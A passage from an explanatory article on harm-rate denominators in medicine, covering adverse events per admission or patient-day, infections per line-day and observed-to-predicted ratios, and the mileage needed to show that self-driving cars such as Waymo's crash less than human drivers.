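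Other studies have found shares both lower and higher than Kennerly's. In Ulm the share was 10.3%. In Linköping, 28 of the 197 harmed patients, or 14%, were harmed before admission, and for 18 of them the responsible care had begun more than 30 days earlier. In the Harvard project, 486 of the 1,133 counted injuries, or 43%, came from care before the sampled stay. The share depends partly on how far back reviewers look, and most of the studies in the 2022 meta-analysis did not report the period they covered.

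Brennan and colleagues had a good reason for counting injuries that patients brought with them from before the sampled stay. Some injuries from a hospital stay come to light only after the patient has gone home, and a reviewer of that stay's file might never learn of them. The team therefore left out 145 injuries that happened during the sampled stay but surfaced later, and used the injuries patients arrived with as a substitute. This works reasonably well over a whole state, because injuries that surface after patients leave one hospital are counted when they are admitted to another. It can fail badly for a single hospital. A specialist centre that repairs other hospitals' surgical mistakes would have a high harm rate because of those mistakes.

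The problem is worse for a rate per patient-day, because no day in this hospital could have caused a harm that the patient already had on arrival. Of Kennerly's 61.4 adverse events per 1,000 patient-days, only 38.1 arose in hospital, and patients arrived with the other 23.3. (The figure per 100 discharges is also 38.1, by coincidence.) Using 61.4 as the risk of a day on the ward would overstate that risk by about 60%.

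Griffin and Resar suggest showing harms present on arrival as a separate bar on a chart but keeping them in the rates. Two separate rates would be clearer. Kennerly's figures would then be 38.1 harms arising in hospital per 1,000 patient-days and 14.4 harms present on arrival per 100 admissions.

### What shorter stays do to the two rates

Harms per admission equal harms per patient-day multiplied by the average stay in days. Kennerly's study reported 0.381 harms per admission and 0.0614 per patient-day, which gives an average stay of 6.2 days. The same relation can be used to check published figures. One Chinese study in the meta-analysis reported 127 adverse events per 100 admissions, the second-highest figure, and 22.4 per 1,000 patient-days, the third-lowest. Both can be right only if patients stayed 57 days on average.

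Shortening stays can change harm per day as well as harm per admission, because some harm arises outside hospital and risk varies from day to day. Suppose Kennerly's hospitals cut the average stay from 6.2 days to 4, patients kept arriving with the same injuries, and each day in hospital stayed as safe as before. The injuries patients arrived with would be spread over fewer days, which would tend to raise harm per day.

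| | 6.2-day stay | 4-day stay |
|---|---|---|
| Harms present on arrival, per 100 admissions | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Harms arising in hospital, per 100 admissions | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| All harms per 100 admissions | 38.1 | 29.7 |
| All harms per 1,000 patient-days | 61.4 | 74.2 |

Harm per admission falls by 22%, while harm per patient-day rises by 21%, because patients arrive with the same number of injuries but stay for fewer days. A manager who tracked harm per patient-day, as Griffin and Resar recommend, would conclude that care had got worse.

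### Risk changes over a stay

The daily risk also varies over a stay. Rutberg and colleagues dated the harm for the 129 patients in Linköping whose harm both occurred and came to light during the stay. It happened in the first four days for 61.2% of them, on days 5 to 8 for 24%, on days 9 to 12 for 8.5%, and later for 6.2%.

Most harms would happen early in a stay even if the daily risk never changed, because fewer patients remain in hospital on each later day. These percentages alone therefore do not show that early days are more dangerous. But the average stay was 8.5 days, so the first four days of each stay can make up at most 4 / 8.5, or 47%, of all patient-days, and less if some patients went home sooner. Since 61% of the harms fell in those days, the daily risk then must have been more than 1.7 times the risk afterwards, even though the patients who remained were presumably sicker.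 The sample is small, and the team seems to have dated only one harm per patient, so a few later harms may be missing.

Operations and new prescriptions probably explain much of the early risk, which is one reason hospitals also count some harms per dose or per day with a catheter in place. Because risk is higher early in a stay, shortening stays raises the rate per patient-day. Suppose a ward causes 6 harms per 100 patients on each of the first four days and 2 per 100 on each later day. With an eight-day stay, that makes 32 harms per 100 admissions and 40 per 1,000 patient-days. If the ward starts sending patients home after five days, the figures become 26 and 52. The rate per patient-day rises 30% because the three days removed were low-risk ones.

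Harm can also lengthen stays, which adds to the denominator. In Linköping, patients with an adverse event stayed 12.8 days on average, and other patients stayed 7.4. Either long stays give more time for harm, or harm keeps patients in hospital. Rutberg and colleagues favour the second explanation because most of the harm came early. That isn't conclusive, since a frail patient may both suffer an early injury and need a long stay anyway. If they are right, the 197 harmed patients spent about 1,060 extra days in hospital, and without those days the rate would have been 38 adverse events per 1,000 patient-days instead of 33.2. For the same number of infections, a hospital whose infections keep patients in bed for an extra month gets a lower daily rate than one whose infections clear up in a week.

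Shorter stays can also distort the rate per admission, because more of the harm from a stay then comes to light at home. In Linköping, 40 of the 197 harmed patients had an injury from their stay that came to light only in the 30 days after discharge. If shorter stays push more injuries into that period, reviewers may miss some of them, and part of the drop in harm per admission would come from recording a smaller share of injuries. A patient who goes home too early and comes back also counts as a second admission, which enlarges the denominator.

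### Adjusting for which patients a hospital treats

In the Harvard study, the share of admissions with an adverse event ranged from 0.6% for newborns to 16.1% for vascular surgery. A hospital with many vascular patients would therefore have a high rate even with excellent care. To adjust for this when comparing groups of patients, Brennan and colleagues had three physicians rate each of 470 diagnosis groups from 1 to 6 for how likely it was to lead to an adverse event, then sorted the diagnosis groups into four risk bands. They then calculated what each patient group's rate would have been if every patient group had the same mix of risk bands, a method called direct standardisation.

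The Mexican data from Gutierrez‐Mendoza and colleagues show how it works, with emergency and planned admissions as the two bands. Of all the patients, 81.6% came in as emergencies. At the teaching hospital, 37.5% of emergency patients and 21.1% of planned patients suffered an adverse event, so its adjusted figure is

0.816 × 37.5% + 0.184 × 21.1% = 34.5%

| | Public teaching hospital | Public non-teaching hospital | Private hospital |
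|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions as a share of all | 79% | 91% | 78% |
| Harmed, among emergency patients | 37.5% | 45.3% | 38.5% |
| Harmed, among planned patients | 21.1% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Harmed, all patients | 34.2% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Harmed, adjusted to the same mix | 34.5% | 41.3% | 35.9% |

The adjustment narrows the gap between the two public hospitals from about 9 percentage points to 7, so about a quarter of the gap came from the non-teaching hospital's larger share of emergencies. The rest could be due to worse care or to differences between patients that the two bands do not capture. For example, the harmed patients at the non-teaching hospital had a median age of 57, against 49 at the teaching hospital. Adjusting for age and existing illnesses as well would help, but two patients of the same age with the same diagnosis can still differ in how sick they are, and their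 records may not show it.

Adjusting for patient mix also doesn't correct for differences in how well staff keep notes. In the Mexican study, if a patient's outcome strongly suggested harm but neither the doctors' nor the nurses' notes mentioned it, the reviewer recorded no adverse event. Under that rule, a hospital with incomplete notes looks safer.

Even a perfect correction for age and diagnosis would not settle whether to compare harm per admission or per patient-day. In Ulm, Wolf and colleagues found that general surgery had the most adverse events per 100 admissions of any surgical department (274, against 246 in urology), while urology had the most per 1,000 patient-days (271, against 201 in general surgery). Both departments had just over 20 patients in the study, so neither ranking is secure.

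Adjusting for length of stay can distort comparisons between hospitals, because harm can itself prolong a stay. Gutierrez‐Mendoza and colleagues included length of stay in a statistical model of which patients suffer harm, together with age, other illnesses and type of admission, and found that longer stays went with higher odds of an adverse event. The model is fine for describing patients, but a regulator who used it to compare hospitals would be treating a long stay as a trait that patients brought with them. A hospital whose own infections had kept its patients in bed would then get credit for treating difficult cases.

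## When does medicine count per procedure, per dose or per device-day instead?

For a specific harm, hospitals can narrow the denominator from all admissions or patient-days to the occasions when that harm could occur. They count deaths from anaesthesia per anaesthetic, medication errors per dose, and falls per patient-day. They count infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in a large vein to give treatment, per day that a line is in place.

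### Deaths per anaesthetic

An anaesthetic is easy to count because it is a single event with a clear beginning and end. The Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists (ANZCA) reviews anaesthesia-related deaths every three years. Its *Safety of Anaesthesia* report for 2012–2014 covers 11.4 million anaesthetics in six Australian states and gives a rate of just under three deaths per million inhabitants a year. That rate measures the burden on the whole population, so it would double if people had twice as many operations, even if each was as safe as before. The six states had roughly 22.5 million inhabitants, so the rate implies just under 200 deaths in three years. That is about 1.7 deaths per 100,000 anaesthetics, a more useful figure for a patient about to have surgery.

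The rate also depends on which deaths count. ANZCA's *Safety of anaesthesia* report for 2015–2017 cites 542 deaths from any cause per 100,000 within 30 days of an anaesthetic. *Perianesthetic death* (Sato, Ida and colleagues, 2020) reports 41 deaths within 48 hours among 46,378 patients at a Japanese university hospital, or 88 per 100,000, and classifies them by whether anaesthesia was related, contributed or was unrelated. According to *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*, most studies from the preceding ten years found fewer than 10 anaesthesia-related deaths per 100,000 anaesthetics, a half to a third of the 1980s rate. These figures come from different patients, but most of the 300-fold gap between 542 and 1.7 must be due to which deaths are counted, because many people who die within a month of an operation die of the illness that made it necessary.

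Researchers can also lower the rate by leaving risky operations out of the denominator. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* reports no anaesthesia-related deaths at one teaching hospital over eight years. Only two earlier studies had found no such deaths, and both left out heart surgery.

### From doses to admissions

A patient may have one anaesthetic in a hospital stay but dozens of doses of medicine. A very low error rate per dose can therefore become a noticeable risk per admission. Suppose nurses make an error in 1 of every 1,000 doses, and a patient receives ten doses a day for five days. The chance that any one dose is free of error is 0.999, so the chance that all 50 are is 0.999 multiplied by itself 50 times, or 0.951. The remaining 4.9% is the share of admissions with at least one error. In general, for an error rate of *p* per dose and *n* doses,

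share of admissions with an error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Errors per dose | Errors per 100 admissions | Admissions with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 39.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 99.5% |

When errors are rare, the last two columns are almost the same, because few patients experience two. They separate as errors become common. (The same arithmetic connects an AI model's error rate per claim with its error rate per response.)

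The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake with one dose doesn't change the chance of a mistake with the next. This is often false. If a doctor writes the wrong strength on a prescription, the patient may get the wrong dose every time. If every error in the example came from a prescription that spoiled all 50 of a patient's doses, the error rate would still be 1 in 1,000 doses, but only 0.1% of admissions would have an error. If no patient had more than one error, 5% of admissions would have one. The rate per dose therefore only shows that the share of admissions affected is between 0.1% and 5%.

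The formula also uses the same number of doses for every patient. If half the patients stayed one day and half stayed nine, the average would still be five days, but the share with an error would be 4.8% instead of 4.9%. At 1 error in 100 doses the gap is larger, 34.5% against 39.5%, because more of the errors happen to long-stay patients who have already had one.

Hospital data show roughly how much harm clusters. If the adverse events among the Ulm surgical patients had fallen at random, 86% of the patients would have had at least one, but only 75% did. In the 2018 Massachusetts study, the expected share was 29% and the actual share was 24%. In Kennerly's study the two figures nearly matched, at 31.7% and 32.1%. Treating the events as independent was therefore a tolerable approximation for these injuries, though it usually overstated the number of patients harmed. Dosing errors probably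 cluster more, since a single prescription determines many doses.

The 6.6 drug injuries per 100 admissions in the 1995 Boston study amount to 2.5 per 1,000 medication orders, since the average patient had about 27 orders. If doctors had written only 20 orders per patient, with the same risk for each, there would have been 5.0 injuries per 100 admissions but still 2.5 per 1,000 orders. A rate per order doesn't reflect the injuries a hospital prevents by avoiding unnecessary drugs.

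If the errors in the worked example caused harm as rarely as those in Boston (under 1%), 5 errors per 100 admissions would mean about one injury in 2,100 admissions. To know how often it harms patients, a hospital must also convert errors to injuries, and the share of errors that cause harm varies with the drugs and the patients.

### Infections per line-day

A central line can let germs into the blood for as long as it stays in place, so hospitals count line-days. Each day, staff record how many patients on each ward have a line, then add up the daily totals. Ten patients who each have a line for three days make 30 line-days, however long they stay in hospital afterwards.

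CDC's *2021 National and State HAI Progress Report* gives national totals for healthcare-associated infections (HAIs). The rates below, calculated from those totals, divide the same infections by two different denominators.

| | Adult and child intensive care | Other wards | Newborn intensive care | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line infections | 14,003 | 11,863 | 1,155 | 27,021 |
| Line-days | 10.8 million | 17.0 million | 1.3 million | 29.1 million |
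| Patient-days | 21.6 million | 117.0 million | 6.3 million | 144.9 million |
| Infections per 1,000 line-days | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Infections per 1,000 patient-days | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Patient-days with a line | 50% | 15% | 21% | 20% |

The last three rows are connected:

infections per patient-day = infections per line-day × share of patient-days with a line

An intensive care patient was 6.4 times as likely as a ward patient to get a line infection on a given day. Most of that gap comes from the use of lines, since intensive care patients were 3.4 times as likely to have one. Each line-day was only 1.9 times as risky. A hospital that wants to prevent these infections needs to know both numbers, because keeping lines clean lowers the infections per line-day and removing lines lowers the share of patients who have one. (The totals are from a pandemic year, when infections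 were unusually common.)

Dividing by device-days assumes that each day is about equally risky. The guideline *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals* (Patel, Advani and colleagues, 2023) puts the daily risk of acquiring bacteria in the urine at 3% to 7% for patients with a catheter, a tube that drains the bladder. At 5% a day, the formula used for doses gives a cumulative risk of 30% after one week and 51% after two. The risk of an actual infection is far lower, because most people with bacteria in their urine are not ill, but it also grows with time. Patel and colleagues call the duration of catheter use the most important risk factor.

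### Falls per patient-day

Falls aren't tied to a device or procedure that hospitals could count. A patient can fall while walking to the toilet, getting out of a chair or turning over in bed, and nobody records how often patients do these things. Hospitals therefore usually report falls per 1,000 patient-days. If the average stay is five days, 4 falls per 1,000 patient-days equals 2 falls per 100 admissions.

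Patient-days only approximate the opportunities to fall. If a ward has 30 patients, ten of whom cannot leave their beds, and three falls in a 30-day month, its rate is 3.3 falls per 1,000 patient-days. If only patients who can walk fell, the rate among them is 5 per 1,000 patient-days. A ward would look safer if it had more immobile patients, or if its nurses discouraged patients from getting up, although staying in bed weakens them. Counting only the days of patients who can walk would make it fairer to compare wards with different numbers of immobile patients, but a ward could still lower its rate by keeping people in their chairs.

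### When preventing infections raises the rate

Urinary catheters show a more serious problem with counting only the opportunities for harm. According to Patel and colleagues, up to half of hospital patients who get a catheter may not need it. The surest way to prevent a catheter infection is not to insert the catheter, but staff can most easily do without catheters in patients who were at low risk anyway.

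Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patient-days and 20,000 catheter-days a year. Half of the catheter-days belong to low-risk patients, who get 1 infection per 1,000 catheter-days, and half to high-risk patients, who get 5. The hospital then stops using catheters in the low-risk patients.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter-days | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Infections | 60 | 50 |
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 3.0 | 5.0 |
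| Infections per 1,000 patient-days | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The hospital prevented ten infections and did no additional harm, but its rate per catheter-day rose by two-thirds. A regulator who judged hospitals by that rate would penalise it for the improvement. Patel and colleagues suggest that patient-days may be the better denominator where catheter use has fallen a lot or only high-risk catheters remain.

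A similar change in the mix of patients may happen in practice. *Successful reduction of urinary catheter placement for correct and incorrect indications* describes a hospital programme that cut catheter-days by a third, from 1,898 to 1,269 per 10,000 bed-days. The share of patients with a catheter fell from 19.8% to 10.3%, but those who still had one kept it for 7.4 days on average, up from 5.8. The rise in duration could be due to chance (p = 0.16), but it is also what we would expect if the hospital had mostly eliminated short, low-risk uses.

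An infection rate per catheter-day also misses other harms. Patients with a catheter are about five times as likely to have a non-infectious complication, such as injury to the urethra, as an infectious one. Removing unnecessary catheters prevents those injuries too, but the infection rate doesn't reflect that. Staff may also replace a catheter with an external device, which can itself lead to infection. That infection does not count as catheter-associated, so the hospital's figures would improve even if the patient was no better off. The guideline recommends that hospitals consider tracking both kinds of harm.

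### Observed and predicted infections

CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network, the main US infection surveillance system, collects data from more than 38,000 healthcare facilities. CDC publishes one ratio for infections and one for device use. Its *FAQs about HAI Progress Report* explains both.

The standardised infection ratio is the number of infections a hospital reported divided by the number predicted by a statistical model. CDC built the model from 2015 national data, and it adjusts for ward type, hospital size and other risk factors. A ratio of 1 means the hospital reported as many infections as predicted, and 0.8 means 20% fewer. In 2021, US hospitals reported 27,021 central-line infections and the predicted number was 29,335, so the national ratio was 0.92.

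The adjustment can reverse a ranking. In 2021, burn intensive care units had 1.61 line infections per 1,000 line-days, and mixed medical and surgical intensive care units had 1.32. But burned skin is a poor barrier to infection, and the model predicted 3.35 for burn units and only 0.95 for mixed units. The ratios of observed to predicted infections are 0.48 and 1.39, so the burn units did much better than expected and the mixed units did worse. Some of the difference probably reflects the pandemic, which filled general intensive care units with sicker patients than those in the 2015 data, making the predictions less accurate.

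The ratio is also less suitable for comparing two hospitals than it appears. Suppose the model predicts 1 infection per 1,000 line-days in intensive care and 0.5 on wards. Two hospitals both have rates of 2 in intensive care and 0.5 on wards, so their care is identical.

| | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| Line-days in intensive care | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Line-days on wards | 1,000 | 9,000 |
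| Infections | 18.5 | 6.5 |
| Predicted infections | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Ratio | 1.95 | 1.18 |

Hospital X has a much higher ratio because it does more of the work that both hospitals do badly. Each hospital's ratio compares it with the national baseline for its own mix of patients, and the two mixes differ. The direct standardisation used for the Mexican hospitals avoids this problem by applying one mix to all of them, but it needs a reliable rate for every type of patient at every hospital, and infections are too rare for that. CDC's advice is not entirely consistent. It says risk adjustment makes fair comparisons between hospitals possible, but it also cautions that the progress report is for tracking each state over time, not for comparing states.

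The infection ratio doesn't solve the catheter problem either, because its model predicts more infections for hospitals with more device-days, as the Pennsylvania Department of Health explains. If the model predicted 3 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the example above, the hospital's ratio would rise from 60/60 = 1.0 before the change to 50/30 = 1.67 after it.

CDC therefore publishes a second measure, the standardised utilisation ratio, which divides actual device-days by predicted device-days. If the model predicted 20,000 catheter-days for the example hospital, this ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Together, the two ratios show that the hospital has halved its catheter use and that the remaining catheters carry more risk. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.67 × 0.5 = 0.83, which matches the one-sixth fall in infections. Patel and colleagues recommend considering such a combined measure,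 which they call a population infection ratio. The two ratios can flag a hospital for review but cannot identify the cause, because, as Patel and colleagues point out, a high infection ratio with low device use can result from more high-risk patients, poor catheter care or too much testing of urine, among other things.

Press coverage often reports a change in the ratio as a change in the number of infections. CDC's *2024 National and State Healthcare-Associated Infections Progress Report* gives a 9% fall in the central-line ratio between 2023 and 2024, which the American Hospital Association (2026) reported as a 9% decrease in infections. If the number of predicted infections had risen by 10% because hospitals used more lines, the number of infections would hardly have changed.

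Managers deciding where to send help also need a count. CDC uses the number of infections above a target, where the target is the predicted number times a target ratio. With a target ratio of 0.75, a large hospital with 60 infections against 50 predicted has a ratio of 1.2 and 22.5 infections above its target. A small hospital with 4 infections against 2 predicted has a worse ratio, 2.0, but only 2.5 infections above its target, so improving the large hospital would spare more patients.

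No adjustment corrects for the share of infections that get recorded. CDC acknowledges that states which check hospitals' data may have higher ratios because they find infections that others miss. A urinary infection also enters the statistics only if somebody sends urine to a laboratory. *Dropping the urine culture* reports 368 catheter infections among hospital patients from 2014 to 2022, over 204,411 catheter-days and 1,260,713 patient-days. That is 1.8 per 1,000 catheter-days, or 0.29 per 1,000 patient-days. After a new ordering form was introduced, the rate of urine tests fell by 61%, and the study reports a sustained reduction in catheter infections. Doctors often test urine unnecessarily and then treat harmless bacteria, so fewer tests may well be better care. But fewer tests would lower the recorded infection rate even if patients got just as many infections. Patel and colleagues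 advise caution in comparing hospitals by their catheter infection rates, because nobody has established that the national definition is valid for that purpose.

### The case against comparing medication error rates

Infection surveillance has one national definition, trained staff and a count of device-days, whereas hospital statistics on medication errors come mostly from voluntary reports. The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) advises against using these statistics to compare hospitals. According to the blog post *More thoughts on having less* (2012), the council first published this position on 11 June 2002. The current version, NCC MERP's *Statement on Medication Error Rates*, extends it to comparisons over time and calls both kinds of comparison "of no value".

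The council gives four reasons. Hospitals that encourage reporting record more errors than hospitals that punish it. Hospitals also define errors differently, and some include mistakes that staff caught before the patient got the drug. They treat different patients with different drugs, so a hospital for the severely ill has more opportunities for error than a rehabilitation clinic. Some rely on voluntary reports, while others actively search for errors.

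The first and last reasons alone could account for large differences between equally safe hospitals. According to Sharek, staff report between 2% and 8% of adverse events. If the shares for medication errors vary as much, two hospitals with 1,000 errors each could record 20 and 80. If both gave the same number of doses, their recorded rates per dose would still differ fourfold.

The council recommends that hospitals learn from individual errors rather than track error rates over time. Hospitals can find weaknesses through methods such as analysing in advance how a process could fail, investigating the causes of errors, reviewing patient files and talking with frontline staff. They can also examine data from infusion pumps and barcode scanners, for example to see how often nurses override a warning. The council considers the quality of the information in a report, and how the hospital responds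 to it, more important than the number of reports.

Not everyone follows this advice. ECRI's *Why benchmarking error rates is never a good measure of performance* describes hospitals that boast of having the lowest medication error rate in their health system, and payers and regulators that still require hospitals to track error rates for comparison.

The council's case is strongest against rates based on voluntary reports, the kind named in the title of its statement. It is weaker against rates from direct observation, in which a trained observer watches nurses give medicines and compares each dose with the doctor's order. The observer counts every dose given or due as an opportunity for error, including doses the nurse forgot, so the rate doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation, cites research by Kenneth Barker, who found that incident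 reports were the least reliable guide to the true error rate. His finding supports replacing the reports with a better count, but only partly supports giving up on rates.

Hospitals that measured errors by direct observation would still differ in their patients and drugs, and they would have to agree on what an error is. Nurses may also be more careful when watched. These problems are serious when comparing hospitals, but they matter much less when a single hospital observes the same wards, using the same definition, before and after a change such as a new drug trolley, and counts errors per dose each time. The council recommends direct observation, but as a way to find weaknesses. Its blanket statement that changes over time have no value as evidence seems too strong for a rate measured this way.

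## How much use does it take to show that an AI system's harm rate is low?

Hardly anyone counts an AI system's uses and harms as thoroughly as an observer on a ward counts doses and errors. Self-driving cars are the main exception, because companies log the miles driven and have to report crashes. We can therefore learn from them how much use it takes to establish that an AI system rarely does harm.

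### Who counts the miles and the crashes

Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies that make or run automated vehicles to report their crashes. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* applies if the automation was on at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies running fully automated cars have five days to report a crash in which somebody is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle needs a tow. They report less damaging crashes monthly.

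Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. When NHTSA first released the data, it warned that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has asked for standardised mileage reports. NHTSA declined to add them in its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and points out that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. That is reasonable for finding defects, since a single crash can reveal a faulty brake however far the car has driven, but it leaves everyone else with only raw counts.

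IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. The researchers examined 736 crashes with the automation on and judged that 159 were serious enough for a police report. Waymo cars were in 89 of them, Cruise cars in 50, Zoox cars in 10 and other companies' cars in 10.

The definition of a reportable crash has also changed. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report a collision in which another vehicle hits the automated car and does less than about $1,000 of damage, unless it meets one of the more serious criteria. This would lower the number of reports even if the cars drove as before.

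California does collect mileage, although its collision reports match press-based incident counts poorly. According to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026), cars with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles on public roads in the year to November 2025. Companies also report each "disengagement", when a safety driver takes over from the automation. Lin and colleagues explain that these reports left out driving in other states, and that commercial services have had different reporting rules from tests. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces broader collision reports and a requirement for mileage data, though Inside Global Tech notes that the duties still depend on permit type.

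The largest mileage count comes from Waymo, the robotaxi firm owned by Google's parent company, which reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Its crash figures come from the reports it files with NHTSA, so outsiders can check them, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has done no harm in *N* units of use, such as miles. Its harm rate need not be zero, because a system with a low but real rate could also have a clean record by luck. As with errors per dose, if each unit independently carries a chance *r* of harm, the chance of no harm at all is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *r* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

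(1 − *r*)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*N* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3 / *N*

This is the rule of three. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon's death rate could still be as high as 3% (the exact limit is 2.95%). After only 10, the rule gives 30% but the exact limit is 26%, so the rule is inaccurate for very small samples. The limit is not an estimate of the surgeon's actual death rate. We would expect 100 operations without a death from a surgeon whose rate is one in a million, but that record cannot distinguish them from a surgeon whose rate is 1%.

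By the same rule, showing that a rate is below *r* takes 3 / *r* units of harm-free use. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in the first half of 2026. To show that it kills people less often than that, an automated car would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the 2024 rate, 250 million would be enough, so the required distance grows as human drivers become safer.

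Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation. Using the death rate of the time, they calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles, which would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

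Waymo has since driven almost exactly that distance, mostly carrying paying passengers. It had driven 56.7 million miles by the time of the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and the total is now nearly five times as high. But Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to get a statistically significant result for deaths, so it doesn't publish a separate one.

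Even a car that killed people half as often as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 294 million miles without causing a death, because it would be expected to cause 1.5 deaths over that distance. Each death also increases the number of miles needed. With one death on record, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, the expected number of deaths at which there is a 5% chance of seeing one or fewer.

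| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.02 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million |
| 1 | 465 million |
| 2 | 617 million |
| 3 | 760 million |

Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. Suppose automated cars cause 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Over 14 billion miles, far more than automated cars have driven, human drivers would cause about 143 deaths and automated cars about 114. The human figure would vary by about 12 through chance, so a gap of 29 would usually be statistically significant.

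It takes much less use to show a low rate for more common harms. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so fewer than a million miles without one would show a lower rate. Crashes with a serious injury or a death happen 0.21 times per million miles, so showing a lower rate would take about 14 million miles without one. This is why Waymo's evidence concerns injuries rather than deaths.

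### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, counting every crash regardless of fault. The intervals below come from the exact Poisson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a count, and treat the human rate as known exactly. Ignoring the sampling error in the human rate makes little difference, because the human figures cover billions of miles.

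| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Even the least favourable end of each interval is a large improvement. But the 95% figure is based on only three crashes, so the true reduction could easily be below 90%.

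Waymo also reports results by city. It lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because its cars had none there, but the strength of this evidence varies greatly among the three cities.

| | Miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | below 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
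| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

The rule of three puts the upper limit on Waymo's serious crash rate in Atlanta at 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo could therefore be driving somewhat worse than people there, although its results elsewhere make this unlikely.

The improvement also varies a lot by type of crash.

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
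|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles colliding sideways | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. An automated car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, though abrupt braking may make such crashes more likely. The table doesn't show which vehicle hit the other, so it can't be used to separate these explanations.

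### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo's human benchmark uses police records. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68. Without this correction, the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers would fall from 1,024 to 696, and Waymo's estimated reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. In its September 2026 announcement, Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" and estimates that at least 841 people avoided injury, a number that would be 513 without the correction.

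Some correction is appropriate because Waymo has to report even an alleged injury. But the size of the correction comes from national data, and reporting may differ between cities. The interval of 79% to 85% doesn't include this uncertainty. The correction can't explain most of the improvement, though, because Waymo's reductions are just as large for serious-injury and airbag crashes, where it makes no correction.

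Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the benchmark includes people who were drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Comparing Waymo with typical driving is useful for public health, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi would want a comparison with other careful drivers. Nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so that rate can't be calculated. The human-driven cars are also older on average, but this seems to matter little. In a study of 25 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, the rate of bodily injury claims for Waymo was 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models.

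Waymo's cars also sometimes travel with nobody inside to injure, which makes their injury rate per mile look better. This probably isn't a major factor, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

The best outside check is the IIHS study, which found 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same locations. Waymo's figure is an 82% reduction, but the two are not directly comparable because the IIHS count includes crashes without injuries. The study is not fully independent, because IIHS used Waymo's mileage and Waymo lists the institute among its research partners. Lin and colleagues describe this as a general problem, because the company with the best data also has an interest in the result. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars drive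 only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results therefore provide little evidence about country roads, and none about snow, which is rare in Waymo's cities.

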